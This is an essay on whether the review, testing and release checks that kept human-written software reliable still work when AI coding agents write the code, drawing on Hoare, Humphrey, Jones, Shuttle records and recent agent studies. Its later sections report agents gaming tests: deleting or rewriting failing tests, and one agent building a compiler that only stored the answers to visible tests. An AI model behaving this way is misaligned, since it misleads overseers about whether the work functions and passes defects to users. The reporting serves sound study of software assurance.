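# Human software reliability as a benchmark for AI coding agents: review, testing and safeguards

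## Why might the checks matter more than the programmer?

Software is reliable to the extent that it keeps doing what its users need. Programmers constantly make mistakes, and they rely on code review, testing and cautious releases to catch those mistakes or limit the harm. AI systems now write a large share of new code, so it matters whether these checks work as well for them as they have for people.

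Before AI coding agents existed, Tony Hoare looked back at twenty years of gloomy forecasts about software reliability in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). By crude estimates, professional programs reached customers with one to ten defects per thousand lines of code. A defect is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has yet caused trouble, and the number per thousand lines is the defect density. At those rates, a program of a million lines has 1,000 to 10,000 defects, any one of which could in principle upset the whole system. Researchers, including Hoare, had responded with methods for proving mathematically that a program is correct, but industry had hardly used them.

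Yet the disasters had not come. Hoare cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, which found that software errors caused only ten or so. Most of those deaths came from a couple of cases of wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers updated thousands of times a year.

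### Hoare's explanations

Hoare's first explanation is management and review. He thought projects mostly go wrong at the start, when people misunderstand what the customer needs or begin programming too soon. Well-run companies therefore have their best engineers review the plans before anyone writes code, and hold further reviews at every later stage. The designer has to give colleagues reasons to believe the design is right, and must rework it and present it again if they are not satisfied.

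On testing, Hoare had to answer the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known objection that tests can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. He answered partly that good tests check the process that produced the code as much as the code itself. He also advised teams to plan severe tests before the program exists and to design more than they will have time to run. They should choose which ones to run at random, at the last minute, so that programmers in a hurry cannot shape the program to fit the tests. After each batch of changes, they should rerun a large standing collection of tests, including every test that caught an earlier bug. Even so, these reruns reportedly executed less than thirty per cent of the code.

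Hoare's third explanation, debugging in use, does the most to resolve the puzzle. He compared defects to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Programmers swat the vicious ones and live with the rest. This works because people use even general-purpose programs in highly repetitive ways, so they follow the same few paths through the code and soon encounter any errors there. He reported that in a mature system, analysis of a typical newly found error often suggests that its circumstances will not recur for five thousand years. If a hundred such errors turn up each year, the code must hold about half a million (100 × 5,000). Fixing every one that appears would remove 100,000 in a thousand years, a fifth of the total.

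On this account, a program can be full of defects and still serve its users well, as long as they use it in ways that earlier use has already cleared of errors. But Hoare noted that the error rate rises sharply again when a new version arrives. A codebase that changes faster, as one might expect with AI agents working on it, would therefore spend less of its life with a low error rate.

The last of the four is over-engineering. Civil engineers build a beam several times stronger than the load requires, and programmers do something similar when they make software check for conditions that should never arise or stop waiting for a reply that takes too long. Some systems run audits, small programs that search the main data tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that such audits had increased the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours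 to months. Resetting entries this way can lose the occasional record, which is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in air traffic control.

Besides these four, Hoare listed better programming methods, such as languages that automatically reject certain mix-ups between kinds of data. This was the only factor for which he gave theoretical research a large share of the credit.

Hoare's evidence came from conversations with programmers and managers at IBM, Digital and elsewhere, and he offered the two populations of defects as a conjecture for others to test. It has held up reasonably well as a description. The computer scientist John Regehr, returning to the paper sixteen years later, called its thesis largely uncontroversial. His main complaint was that Hoare had said little about modularity, the division of a system into parts that developers can work on without understanding the rest,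 which Regehr would have put at the top of the list.

### One small change, from writing to release

To see how the checks work together, suppose a bank that charges a fee for late credit card payments decides to allow a few days' grace. Under the specification, which defines what the software should do, a payment up to and including three days late incurs no fee. A programmer writes a line that waives the fee when the payment is less than three days late. This is a defect, because the condition should have been "three or less".

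The programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes through checks before anyone merges it into the main codebase. Automated tests run first, executing the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The programmer wrote two tests, one for a payment one day late and one for a payment ten days late, and both pass. A third test, for a payment exactly three days late, would have caught the mistake. Static analysis, in which a tool looks for likely defects without running the code, also finds nothing, because the line would be valid code for a slightly different rule.

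The change then goes to code review, where a person or program other than the author reads it before it is merged. A careful reviewer might check the comparison against the specification and see the problem, but this reviewer sees a short change with passing tests and approves it.

The bank uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to one per cent of customers first, with plans to widen the release if nothing goes wrong. The mistake has passed every check before release and reached users, which makes it an escaped defect. Some of these customers pay on the third day and find a fee on their statement. Each wrong fee is a failure, an occasion when running software does the wrong thing. One defect can cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody pays on the third day. A few people complain, and an engineer makes a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one, before the defect reaches the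 other ninety-nine per cent of customers.

Nobody in this story was especially competent, and the damage was still small.

### Enter the agents

The bank could give the same job to an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and edits code, runs commands and tests, and acts on the results with little step-by-step direction. Simon Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* describes this as a loop. A piece of software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects, returns the output to the model, and repeats until the agent reaches the goal. One of the tools executes code, so the agent can detect errors and try again. The agent would find the fee calculation, write the comparison and some tests, run them and open the pull request. Everything after that could happen as before, with the same inattentive colleague.

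Having an agent write the first draft is already an ordinary way to produce software. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) draws on the annual report of GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code. It reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests that September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. However, the figures count pull requests, not lines of code, and *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that such activity figures do not measure the quality or usefulness of the software.

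Only partial figures exist for the share of lines of code that AI writes. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cited that figure alongside other surveys and concluded that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

### The argument in five premises

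The hopeful view of all this code runs roughly as follows, with the fifth step as the conclusion.

1. Individual programmers err often.
2. The software they write is nevertheless reliable enough for its uses.
3. The checks explain most of the difference.
4. The checks work regardless of who wrote the code.
5. So AI-written code can be made as reliable.

Measured defect rates bear out premise 1, and hardly anyone disputes it. The others are all contested to some degree.

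Premise 2 depends on what counts as "enough". In *Software quality*, John Cook treats this as a matter of economics. He argues that most bugs are inconsequential and that, for most software, reviews and tests reach acceptable quality far more cheaply than proof does. A pacemaker justifies more expense than a video game. This seems right when failures are accidental, but attackers cause them deliberately. Regehr called security the "Achilles' Heel" of software, and Hoare's explanation suggests why. If programs work because users keep to the paths most often used, an attacker who leaves those paths will find bugs that are harmless in ordinary use and exploit them. One reader of Regehr's post objected that deaths are the wrong measure, and that counting lost money and ruined work would make software look much less reliable. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for everyday use but considerably weaker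 for software under attack.

People most often cite Hoare in support of premise 3, but his paper supports it only in part. Review and testing are clearly checks. Debugging in use is also a check, but customers carry it out and bear the consequences. Over-engineering and better programming languages are ways of building software rather than checking it. Hoare also wrote that the general techniques of management and quality control would be useless without engineers who understood their field. An organisation that kept the checks and replaced the engineers would therefore keep only some of what he thought made software reliable. How much that matters is an empirical question that Hoare's survey cannot settle, because he did not try to measure how much each factor contributed.

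The argument needs premise 4 to mean that the checks will find about as large a share of an agent's defects as of a person's. This is a stronger claim than that a test gives the same verdict on the same line of code whoever typed it. Engineers call that share the removal efficiency, and it depends on the kinds of defects present. In an invented example, a set of checks catches 90% of simple slips but only 20% of misunderstood requirements. If a programmer's defects are 80% slips and 20% misunderstandings, the checks catch 76 in every hundred (72 slips and 4 misunderstandings). If an agent's defects split evenly between the two kinds, the same checks catch 55. Nearly twice as many of the agent's defects get through, 45 against 24, although the agent made no more mistakes than the programmer. The real mix might just as well favour the agent.

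Some writers reject premise 4. Ivan Gavran, in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, argues that a few tests suffice for human code only because human mistakes are predictable. *The End of Code Review* (2026) holds that people who review agents' code end up approving it because it looks correct and the tests pass. Agents may also have some control over the checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents fill in intentions that nobody spelled out and may modify their own tests.

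At least one study supports the conclusion. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared agent-written versions of ten well-known Linux utilities with the human-written originals by fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or mutated input to provoke failures. The agents' versions were typically as reliable as the originals and often more so. But the results depended heavily on careful human supervision, and these were familiar programs with working originals to compare against, which most new software lacks. The study shows that agents can match human reliability under good conditions, which is all that "can be made" strictly means, but it doesn't show how often organisations will create those conditions.

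Adam Tornhill defends the general approach but thinks matching human reliability would not be enough. In *Why Human-Level AI Won't Be Enough*, he argues that even if agents wrote code as well as today's best engineers, we would still be in trouble, because agents produce far more code, and opportunities for defects grow with the amount of code and the number of changes. An agent that makes one mistake in a million decisions will make mistakes regularly once it makes millions of decisions. Tornhill doubts that code quality will rise far enough above the human level to cancel this out, so he would accept that agents are unreliable and build environments "where unreliable agents reliably produce acceptable outcomes".

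In *Agentic AI Coding*, published by CodeScene, the company he founded, he says that agents write and maintain all of his production code. Automated tools score how maintainable the code is as the agent generates it, before the agent saves a set of changes, and before it opens a pull request. If the score is poor, the agent has to rework the code. Because agents commonly delete failing tests, the company also blocks changes that reduce the share of code the tests execute. Further tests build the whole product and run it on sample projects with planted problems to check that it finds them.

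CodeScene sells tools of this kind, and Tornhill reports a two- to threefold speed-up on his team's tasks but no count of escaped defects. His account is better evidence of how someone might build such an environment than of how well it works. It also departs from premise 4, because Tornhill does not expect the checks that served human programmers to carry over unchanged. He has added some and tightened others because an agent now writes the code, and he thinks larger systems built at an agent's speed will develop defects unless verification methods improve to match.

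## How many mistakes do programmers make, and how many reach users?

Hoare's estimate of one to ten defects per thousand lines describes software that has already reached customers. Programmers introduce far more than that while writing, and the difference between the two rates roughly measures how many defects the checks remove. Both rates depend heavily on who counted the defects and when they started counting.

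### Mistakes made while writing

The best data on how many defects programmers introduce come from Watts Humphrey's training course, the Personal Software Process, in which developers write about ten small programs and log the defects they find. Humphrey's columns for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, collected in CMU/SEI (2009), include an analysis of more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers. On average, they introduced 120.8 defects per thousand lines, or about one for every eight lines.

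That count includes slips as small as a missing bracket, which the compiler (the tool that translates code into machine instructions) rejects. Humphrey wrote in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, that about half of defects typically turn up in compiling. By his estimate, a product of 50,000 lines starts with about 5,000 defects and enters testing with 2,500. Tests of the separate pieces find about half of those. The team then has to find and remove the rest while testing the whole system, which takes 10 to 20 hours of work per defect. Developers who review their own code carefully do better. According to *Quality Is Free*, an analysis of data from the same course, nearly a quarter of the defects that developers eventually detected were still there when they began testing the pieces.

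These figures may be unreliable because the developers counted their own mistakes, on exercises, while learning a new method. They may have forgotten to log some defects, in which case the true rate would be higher. Error rates on short exercises might also be higher or lower than in ordinary work. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) gave a lower industry average of 50 to 60 errors per thousand lines. The two figures would roughly agree if the lower one left out errors that the compiler catches, but the paper did not explain how the errors were counted. A range of 50 to 120 errors per thousand lines seems about as precise as the evidence allows.

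Humphrey found that many developers readily believed other people introduced a lot of defects, but didn't accept that they did too until they saw their own logs.

### What the checks leave behind

Capers Jones, a consultant who spent decades collecting figures on software projects, is the usual source for removal efficiency, the share of defects that the checks find before release. PPI's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) reproduces his approximate US averages from around 2011, which draw on more than 13,000 projects. He counted defects per function point, a unit for how much a program does for its users, however many lines that takes. The average project introduced 5.00 defects per function point and delivered 0.75, so its removal efficiency was:

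(5.00 − 0.75) ÷ 5.00 = 85%

Jones also split the defects by where they began. Turned into shares of the two totals, his figures come to this:

| Origin of defect | Share of all defects introduced | Share of all defects delivered | Removal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 20% | 31% | 77% |
| Design | 25% | 25% | 85% |
| Coding | 35% | 12% | 95% |
| Documents | 12% | 16% | 80% |
| Faulty fixes | 8% | 16% | 70% |

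Coding mistakes make up 35% of the defects introduced but only 12% of those delivered, while the share from mistakes in the requirements rises from 20% to 31%. This is expected, since a compiler or a test can expose a coding slip but can't check whether the requirements match what the customer wanted. How many mistakes reach users therefore depends on the mix of mistakes as well as their number, as in the earlier invented example of slips and misunderstood requirements.

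The decimal places in these figures are unreliable. *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) describes removal efficiency as a measure of the bugs found before release and those found afterwards through maintenance. This leaves out defects that nobody ever finds, so the true efficiency must be lower than the measured one. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* raises a more basic complaint about an earlier set of Jones's averages. It is unclear what he meant by "defect potentials", his term for defects introduced, and his presentation did not explain how the numbers related to the categories he listed.

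Jones was right, though, to be wary of measuring defects per line of code. If two programs do the same job with ten defects each, and one is twice as long, the longer one has half the defect density but is no better. Comparisons between people and AI agents need to account for this, because the measure favors whichever writes more code for the same job.

Most published defect rates are based on lines of code. Humphrey's columns, which use Jones's data, report defect rates by level of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-step scale of how systematically an organisation manages its software work. Organisations at the lowest level delivered 7.5 defects per thousand lines, and those at the highest delivered 1.05. For embedded software, which runs inside devices, Ganssle gives an average of around 2.5 delivered defects per thousand lines, with 95% of defects removed before delivery.

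Ladkin (2005) reported in *Taking Software Seriously* that he and three other specialists had agreed that good practice at the time meant less than one defect per thousand lines of code. The best results he knew of came from the company Praxis, which achieved 0.22 defects per thousand lines on a system that advises on landing helicopters on ships, and 0.04 on a smart card project, or one defect in 25,000 lines. For at least the helicopter system, the line count included comments and other annotations, which lowers the defect density somewhat.

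Open-source software has similarly low reported defect rates, but they include only the kinds of mistake that a static analysis tool can recognise. SC Magazine's *DHS report open source code quality is up* describes a scanning project that found 0.30 defects per thousand lines in 2006 and 0.25 in a later scan. These scans would not have counted the bank's late-fee error. They are decent evidence that open-source code improved by the tool's measure, but poor evidence that it had fewer defects than other code.

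### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's flight software has an unusually complete record of faults. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), about 275 people supported roughly 420,000 lines of flight software and 1.4 million lines of tools for building and testing it. They kept data on every fault anyone recognised at any stage, including those inspectors found before the software was built. After removing a fault, the team looked for its root cause, fixed the weakness in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the code for similar faults.

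IBM, which wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software, calculated that its checks found about 80% of errors before each new version was built and 98% before that version was first released. Those figures appear in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a review by an outside committee. From 1981 to the time of that review, 16 errors of the most severe class, those that could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, were found in released versions. Eight of them were in code that flew, but no flight triggered them. Twelve less severe errors did occur in flight, and three of these threatened the mission. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, written late in the programme, reports three software errors in flight over the previous 12 years.

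The shuttle flight software was never bug-free, though some admirers called it that. James Orr, who had tested the software, reviewed the record after the last flight and counted 2,764 errors found before the first launch (Orr, 2015, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*). At the time of the Challenger accident in 1986, which software did not cause, the code still held more than 300 errors that were found over the next 25 years. That is roughly 0.7 errors per thousand lines, based on the code's size some years later, 420,000 lines. By Ladkin's standard, this rate is no better than good practice.

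The comparison is a little unfair to the Shuttle team. People who audit the same code for decades will find defects that a commercial company would never discover, so a thorough search raises the recorded defect count and makes the software look worse. But the number is also evidence that defect density is a poor guide to what happens in use.

One of the errors Orr describes was already in the software that flew on the first mission. In September 1981, the four main flight computers froze while the next crew was in the simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain after all three main engines had failed. The backup system took over. The defect appeared only if the computers detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second's.

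Even with records this good, people could disagree about what to count. When the crew of Endeavour tried to meet an Intelsat satellite in orbit, a calculation failed to reach an answer because the software mixed numbers of different precision. An IBM engineer said afterwards that the code was correct and had passed its tests. In a sense this was true, because the requirements had specified the precision and IBM's programmers had made no coding error.

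### Why defects and failures come apart

In a classic 1984 study, Edward Adams of IBM used customers' reports from 1975 to 1980 to estimate how often a typical user would run into each known defect. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarised his results for nine of IBM's major products. The averages were as follows.

| Average running time before a user meets the defect | Share of defects | Share of failures |
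|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. In a program with 1,000 defects in these proportions, the 334 that cause failures least often would each affect a given user once in 5,000 years, so together they would cause that user a failure about once in 15 years (5,000 ÷ 334). The four that cause failures most often would together cause about 2.5 a year (4 ÷ 1.58), and all 1,000 would cause about 8.4 a year.

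Suppose the developers fix only the 14 defects in the bottom two rows. The program still has 986 defects, but failures drop by more than half, to about 3.9 a year. If they instead fix the 616 defects in the top two rows, they fix 44 times as many, but the user still sees about 8.2 failures a year. Judged by the number of defects left, the second program would seem far better than the first.

The proportions were nearly the same for all nine products, though these were all mainframe products from one company. The long times, such as 5,000 years, are estimates from a statistical model and refer to a single user. With 5,000 customers running the software continuously, each of the rarest defects would affect a customer about once a year, which is how IBM could learn of them. The table omits defects too rare for any customer to report, so the real share of harmless defects was probably larger.

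Adams's data mostly fit Hoare's image of vicious and gentle mosquitoes, but Hoare imagined two very distinct populations. The shares in the table shrink steadily from row to row, without a gap that would separate the two. Developers who fix what users report will therefore see quick gains at first and then smaller and smaller ones, with no clear point to stop.

It may even be better to leave the rarest defects alone, because fixes can introduce new ones. Humphrey thought that developers who took the problem seriously could get the share of faulty fixes down to 5% or less. At 5%, if a new defect causes as many failures as the average one in the table (0.0084 a year), each fix adds an average of 0.0004 failures a year (0.05 × 0.0084). Removing a defect that causes one failure every 5,000 years prevents only 0.0002 failures a year, so the fix would cause about twice as many failures as it prevents.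 Cobb and Mills reported that Adams had traced most failures to earlier attempts at a fix. They were arguing against debugging as a method, and Jones's averages attribute only 8% of introduced defects to faulty fixes. "Most" may therefore be too strong for software in general, but the calculation above does not depend on it.

It treats all failures as equally bad and all users as honest. The defect in the Shuttle's abort software was extremely rare, but any sensible engineer would still have fixed it.

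### Which humans?

Developers varied widely around Humphrey's average of 120.8. The best quarter of his 810 developers introduced 61.9 defects per thousand lines, the best 10% introduced 28.9, and the best 1% introduced 11.2, less than a tenth of the overall average. Some of that spread must be luck or poor record-keeping, since each developer wrote only a handful of short programs and those who logged the fewest defects ranked best. Even at the rate of the best 1%, developers would introduce about 11,000 defects into a million-line system before any checks began.

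Organisations differ as well, though people disagree about why. Average delivered defects fall sevenfold from the bottom to the top of the maturity scale. The averages can't show whether disciplined management causes the drop, because organisations at the top may also have better engineers, more money or stricter customers. Ladkin denied that anyone had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a maturity model and product quality. *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that the Shuttle team had the top rating. The team also had staffing and testing time that few commercial teams will ever get.

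The least mature organisations delivered 7.5 defects per thousand lines, nearly 190 times the rate of 0.04 in Praxis's smart card project. Differences in counting explain part of that gap but surely not most of it. Since both rates come from human work, a claim that an AI agent codes "at human level" means very little until someone specifies which people, what kind of software, and whether defects are counted before or after the checks.

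### What nobody wrote down

The course logs contain only mistakes that a developer noticed and bothered to record. If a programmer types a wrong condition and corrects it before saving the file, almost no dataset will include the mistake. An AI agent's false starts are much easier to recover, because the software that runs it can log every command and edit. Comparing an agent's full log with a person's pull request would compare the agent's rough drafts with the person's finished work. It is fairer to compare them at the pull request or later, where both leave the same kind of record.

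Defect counts after release are incomplete for a different reason, which is that they depend on who uses the software and who looks for defects. A program with no users has no reported defects. Humphrey mentioned a program that had supported a website for more than two years before a security audit found one functional defect and 16 security defects. *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) argues that researchers have rarely studied either the people who build software or the people who use it, and that, apart from better tools for finding mistakes, there has been little progress since the 1970s in understanding what makes software reliable.

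Most of these numbers are also old. Editors now flag many of the mistakes that Humphrey's developers found only when they compiled, so a programmer today might well start with a lower error rate. A new measurement would be worthwhile, but programmers who work without AI are getting harder to find because agents already draft so many pull requests.

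## What do automated tests catch, and do they still work when an AI agent writes the code?

Humphrey estimated that testing a program's parts separately finds only about half of its defects. The rest survive partly because each kind of automated check is good at finding some mistakes and nearly useless against others.

Suppose a function calculates the bank's late fee from the due date, the payment date and the balance owed. It should charge nothing if the payment is up to three days late, and 2% of the balance if it is later. The table lists six mistakes this code could contain and the check best suited to finding each.

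| Check | How it works | Defect it finds in the fee function |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs one piece of code alone on chosen inputs | A payment exactly three days late incurs a fee |
| Integration test | Runs several pieces together | The payment system supplies the balance in dollars but the function expects cents, so the fee is a hundred times too small |
| Regression test | Repeats earlier tests after each change, including those that caught old bugs | A rewrite brings back last year's bug, which treated a bill due on 30 December and paid on 8 January as early |
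| Property-based test | Generates random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them, such as "no fee is below zero" | A customer who has overpaid has a negative balance and gets a negative fee |
| Fuzzing | Feeds in random or malformed input and watches for crashes | A blank payment date crashes the program |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it | For one type of account, the code returns the fee without ever setting it |

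The pairings aren't strict. A unit test with a negative balance would also have caught the negative fee, but only if somebody had thought of customers who overpay. Property-based testing and fuzzing, together called randomized testing, can find cases that nobody thought of. But the computer makes up the inputs, so nobody has worked out the right answers for them. Testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether an output is correct, and a good one can be hard to find. A property-based test uses a general rule as its oracle. Fuzzing mostly looks for crashes, so it would miss a wrong fee that doesn't crash the program.

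Static analysis can examine code paths that no test runs, but it finds only mistakes that fit a general pattern, so it can't check the code against this bank's own rules for charges. None of the six checks would catch the error if the bank meant three working days but the specification said "three days".

### What a pass is evidence of

As Dijkstra pointed out, tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Any real set of tests covers a tiny sample of the inputs, and only a mathematical proof can rule out a failure on the rest.

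A random sample of inputs can still be informative. Suppose a program fails on one in every 1,000 inputs its users supply. If a tester draws 3,000 of those inputs at random, the chance that all of them pass is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So 3,000 passes are decent evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They are not evidence that it is zero, and they reveal little about inputs that ordinary users never supply, such as an attacker's.

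Hand-picked tests don't support this calculation. They depend on a guess about where mistakes are likely, which is why Gavran thinks they suit human code better than an agent's. Even with a random sample, the calculation holds only if nobody wrote the code with those 3,000 inputs in mind, because a program that handled only those inputs correctly would also pass.

### Coverage and planted defects

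Teams often judge their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. It helps them find untested code. Hoare reported that as teams pushed coverage towards 100%, they kept finding errors up to the last line tested. In critical space software, testing this thorough reportedly cost about four times as much.

But a test can run a line without checking it properly. In the bank's original story, the programmer tested one payment a day late, which runs the line that waives the fee, and another ten days late, which runs the line that charges it. Together the two tests reach full line coverage but miss the defect. A test that ran the same code without checking the result would raise coverage just as much.

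In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small defects in the programs, and counted how many each set caught. Larger sets tended to have higher coverage and to catch more defects. After the researchers controlled for size, coverage was not strongly correlated with the number of defects caught. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites this result as a reason to treat coverage as a weak proxy for finding faults. A manager who demands 90% coverage may therefore get tests that execute many more lines without finding many more defects.

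One way to judge tests is to plant defects in the code, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing "three or less" with "less than three", and reruns the tests. At least one test should then fail, and if none does, the tests have a gap. The bank's two tests would both pass after this change, showing the programmer that nobody had tested day three.

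The method takes a lot of computing, because each planted defect needs its own test run. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them. Google made the method practical by planting defects only in lines that a programmer has just changed and skipping code, such as logging, where a test would be pointless. During code review, its tool shows the author and the reviewer which planted defects the tests missed.

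In a 2021 study of almost 15 million planted defects, Goran Petrović and colleagues at Google found that developers who used the mutation testing tool wrote more tests and left fewer planted defects undetected over time. The researchers also looked back at serious bugs that had got through. For about 70% of them, the tool would have reported a closely related planted defect that the tests missed, if it had been running when developers made the faulty change. This is fairly good evidence that planted defects resemble real ones, though a developer might have ignored the report. Mutation testing also can't reveal code that somebody forgot to write, because there is nothing to change.

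### Centaur's thousand machines

Dan Luu's account of Centaur, a small company that designed processors to compete with Intel's, suggests that testing can keep a product reliable with little code review. Luu worked there for about a decade, and he writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It had no unit tests and almost no hand-written tests, and engineers reviewed each other's code only when someone wanted help with a tricky piece.

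Centaur relied instead on randomized testing at a scale few software companies attempt. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Roughly 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests. The rest reran old tests that had once caught a bug, and a full pass took three months. Before submitting a change, a designer ran a shorter set of tests that took about ten minutes. One or two engineers sorted the failures as they came in, rejecting false alarms and fixing the test generator when it had caused them.

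Luu argues that this uses computing time more efficiently. Most software teams rerun the same tests on every change, perhaps a thousand times a day. Running a thousand different tests would take the same computing time and be much more likely to find a new bug.

Half the engineers were testers, and the whole company spent about a tenth of its time in a freeze, looking for bugs and adding no features. Development therefore took 45% of its effort (0.5 × 0.9) and testing took 55%. Luu thinks the skill of full-time testers probably mattered more than anything else on the list, so a company that bought the machines without hiring such testers might get worse results.

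This is one former employee's account, without a published list of bugs, and it concerns hardware. A processor has an unusually exact specification, and designers can compare its results with a simulator's, so they have a good way to check the results of almost any random program, which a company that makes a calendar app lacks. Luu has often heard this objection and reports that the method has worked on every kind of software that people named as an exception. I would want someone other than the method's advocate to confirm that, but the case does show that a team can build a very complicated product reliably without routine review.

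### When the agent writes the tests

An AI agent can often fit its code to the tests, because it wrote them or can read them while it works. Centaur's chip designers could not do this, because a machine would not generate the tests until the following night.

Sometimes this happens when the agent isn't trying to game the tests. Suppose an agent reads "up to three days late" as excluding the third day. It writes "less than three" in the code, then writes a test that expects a fee on day three. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading as the code. Human programmers do this too. Sion and April point out that textbooks have long advised programmers against testing their own work, and that standards for critical software require independent verification.

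Agents' tests can also be weak. As of June 2026, Luu found that everyone he spoke to who cared about testing rated the tests agents write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, described the standard agents aim for as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, Andrew Ng instead calls AI quite good at writing tests. Luu suspects such praise comes mostly from people who did little testing before. Ng does say he never took up writing tests first, because it was too much work. Both could be right, since even mediocre tests are much better than none.

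Ng tells agents to focus their testing on the components that other software will build on. A bug on a web page is usually easy to see, but one deep in the system may surface weeks later, after everyone has forgotten how that part works.

### What tests miss even when the agent can't see them

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgements of people who run open-source projects in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects. An agent writes a patch for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes tests that the agent doesn't see.

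METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by five AI models, as if deciding whether to merge them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Nobody told them who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

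Not all of the rejected patches were defective. Maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

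However, a gap remains with newer models. *SWE-Gate* (2026) ran a second set of tests on agents' patches to check the kind of constraints reviewers impose. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) failed the second set, even though the agents had been given the constraints. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than average, with 67 of its 227 patches (30%) failing.

### What happens when the agent can see them

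Visible tests add a further problem, because an agent can keep revising its code until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents got a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, without adding any requirement that the specification lacked. They defined the gap as:

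gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs still turned out well.

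In the most extreme case described, an agent asked to build a compiler produced a program that just stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software directing the agent discarded it because the fake scored higher on the visible tests.

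Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The label seems too broad, because they found deliberate cheating to be rare. More often, an agent built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Human programmers who worked only from single-feature tests might leave a gap too, but the study had no human comparison.

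Showing the agent more tests did not reliably help. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

They also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs but only 83% of the hidden tests. Almost all its failures came from failing to reject invalid programs, and the well-known collection contained only valid ones.

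*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents that could run the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the software library they had been asked to build unused or missing. Agents without access to the tests built too little of the library. Withholding the tests therefore has a drawback, since an honest agent also uses them to see what remains to be done.

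### How often do agents cheat?

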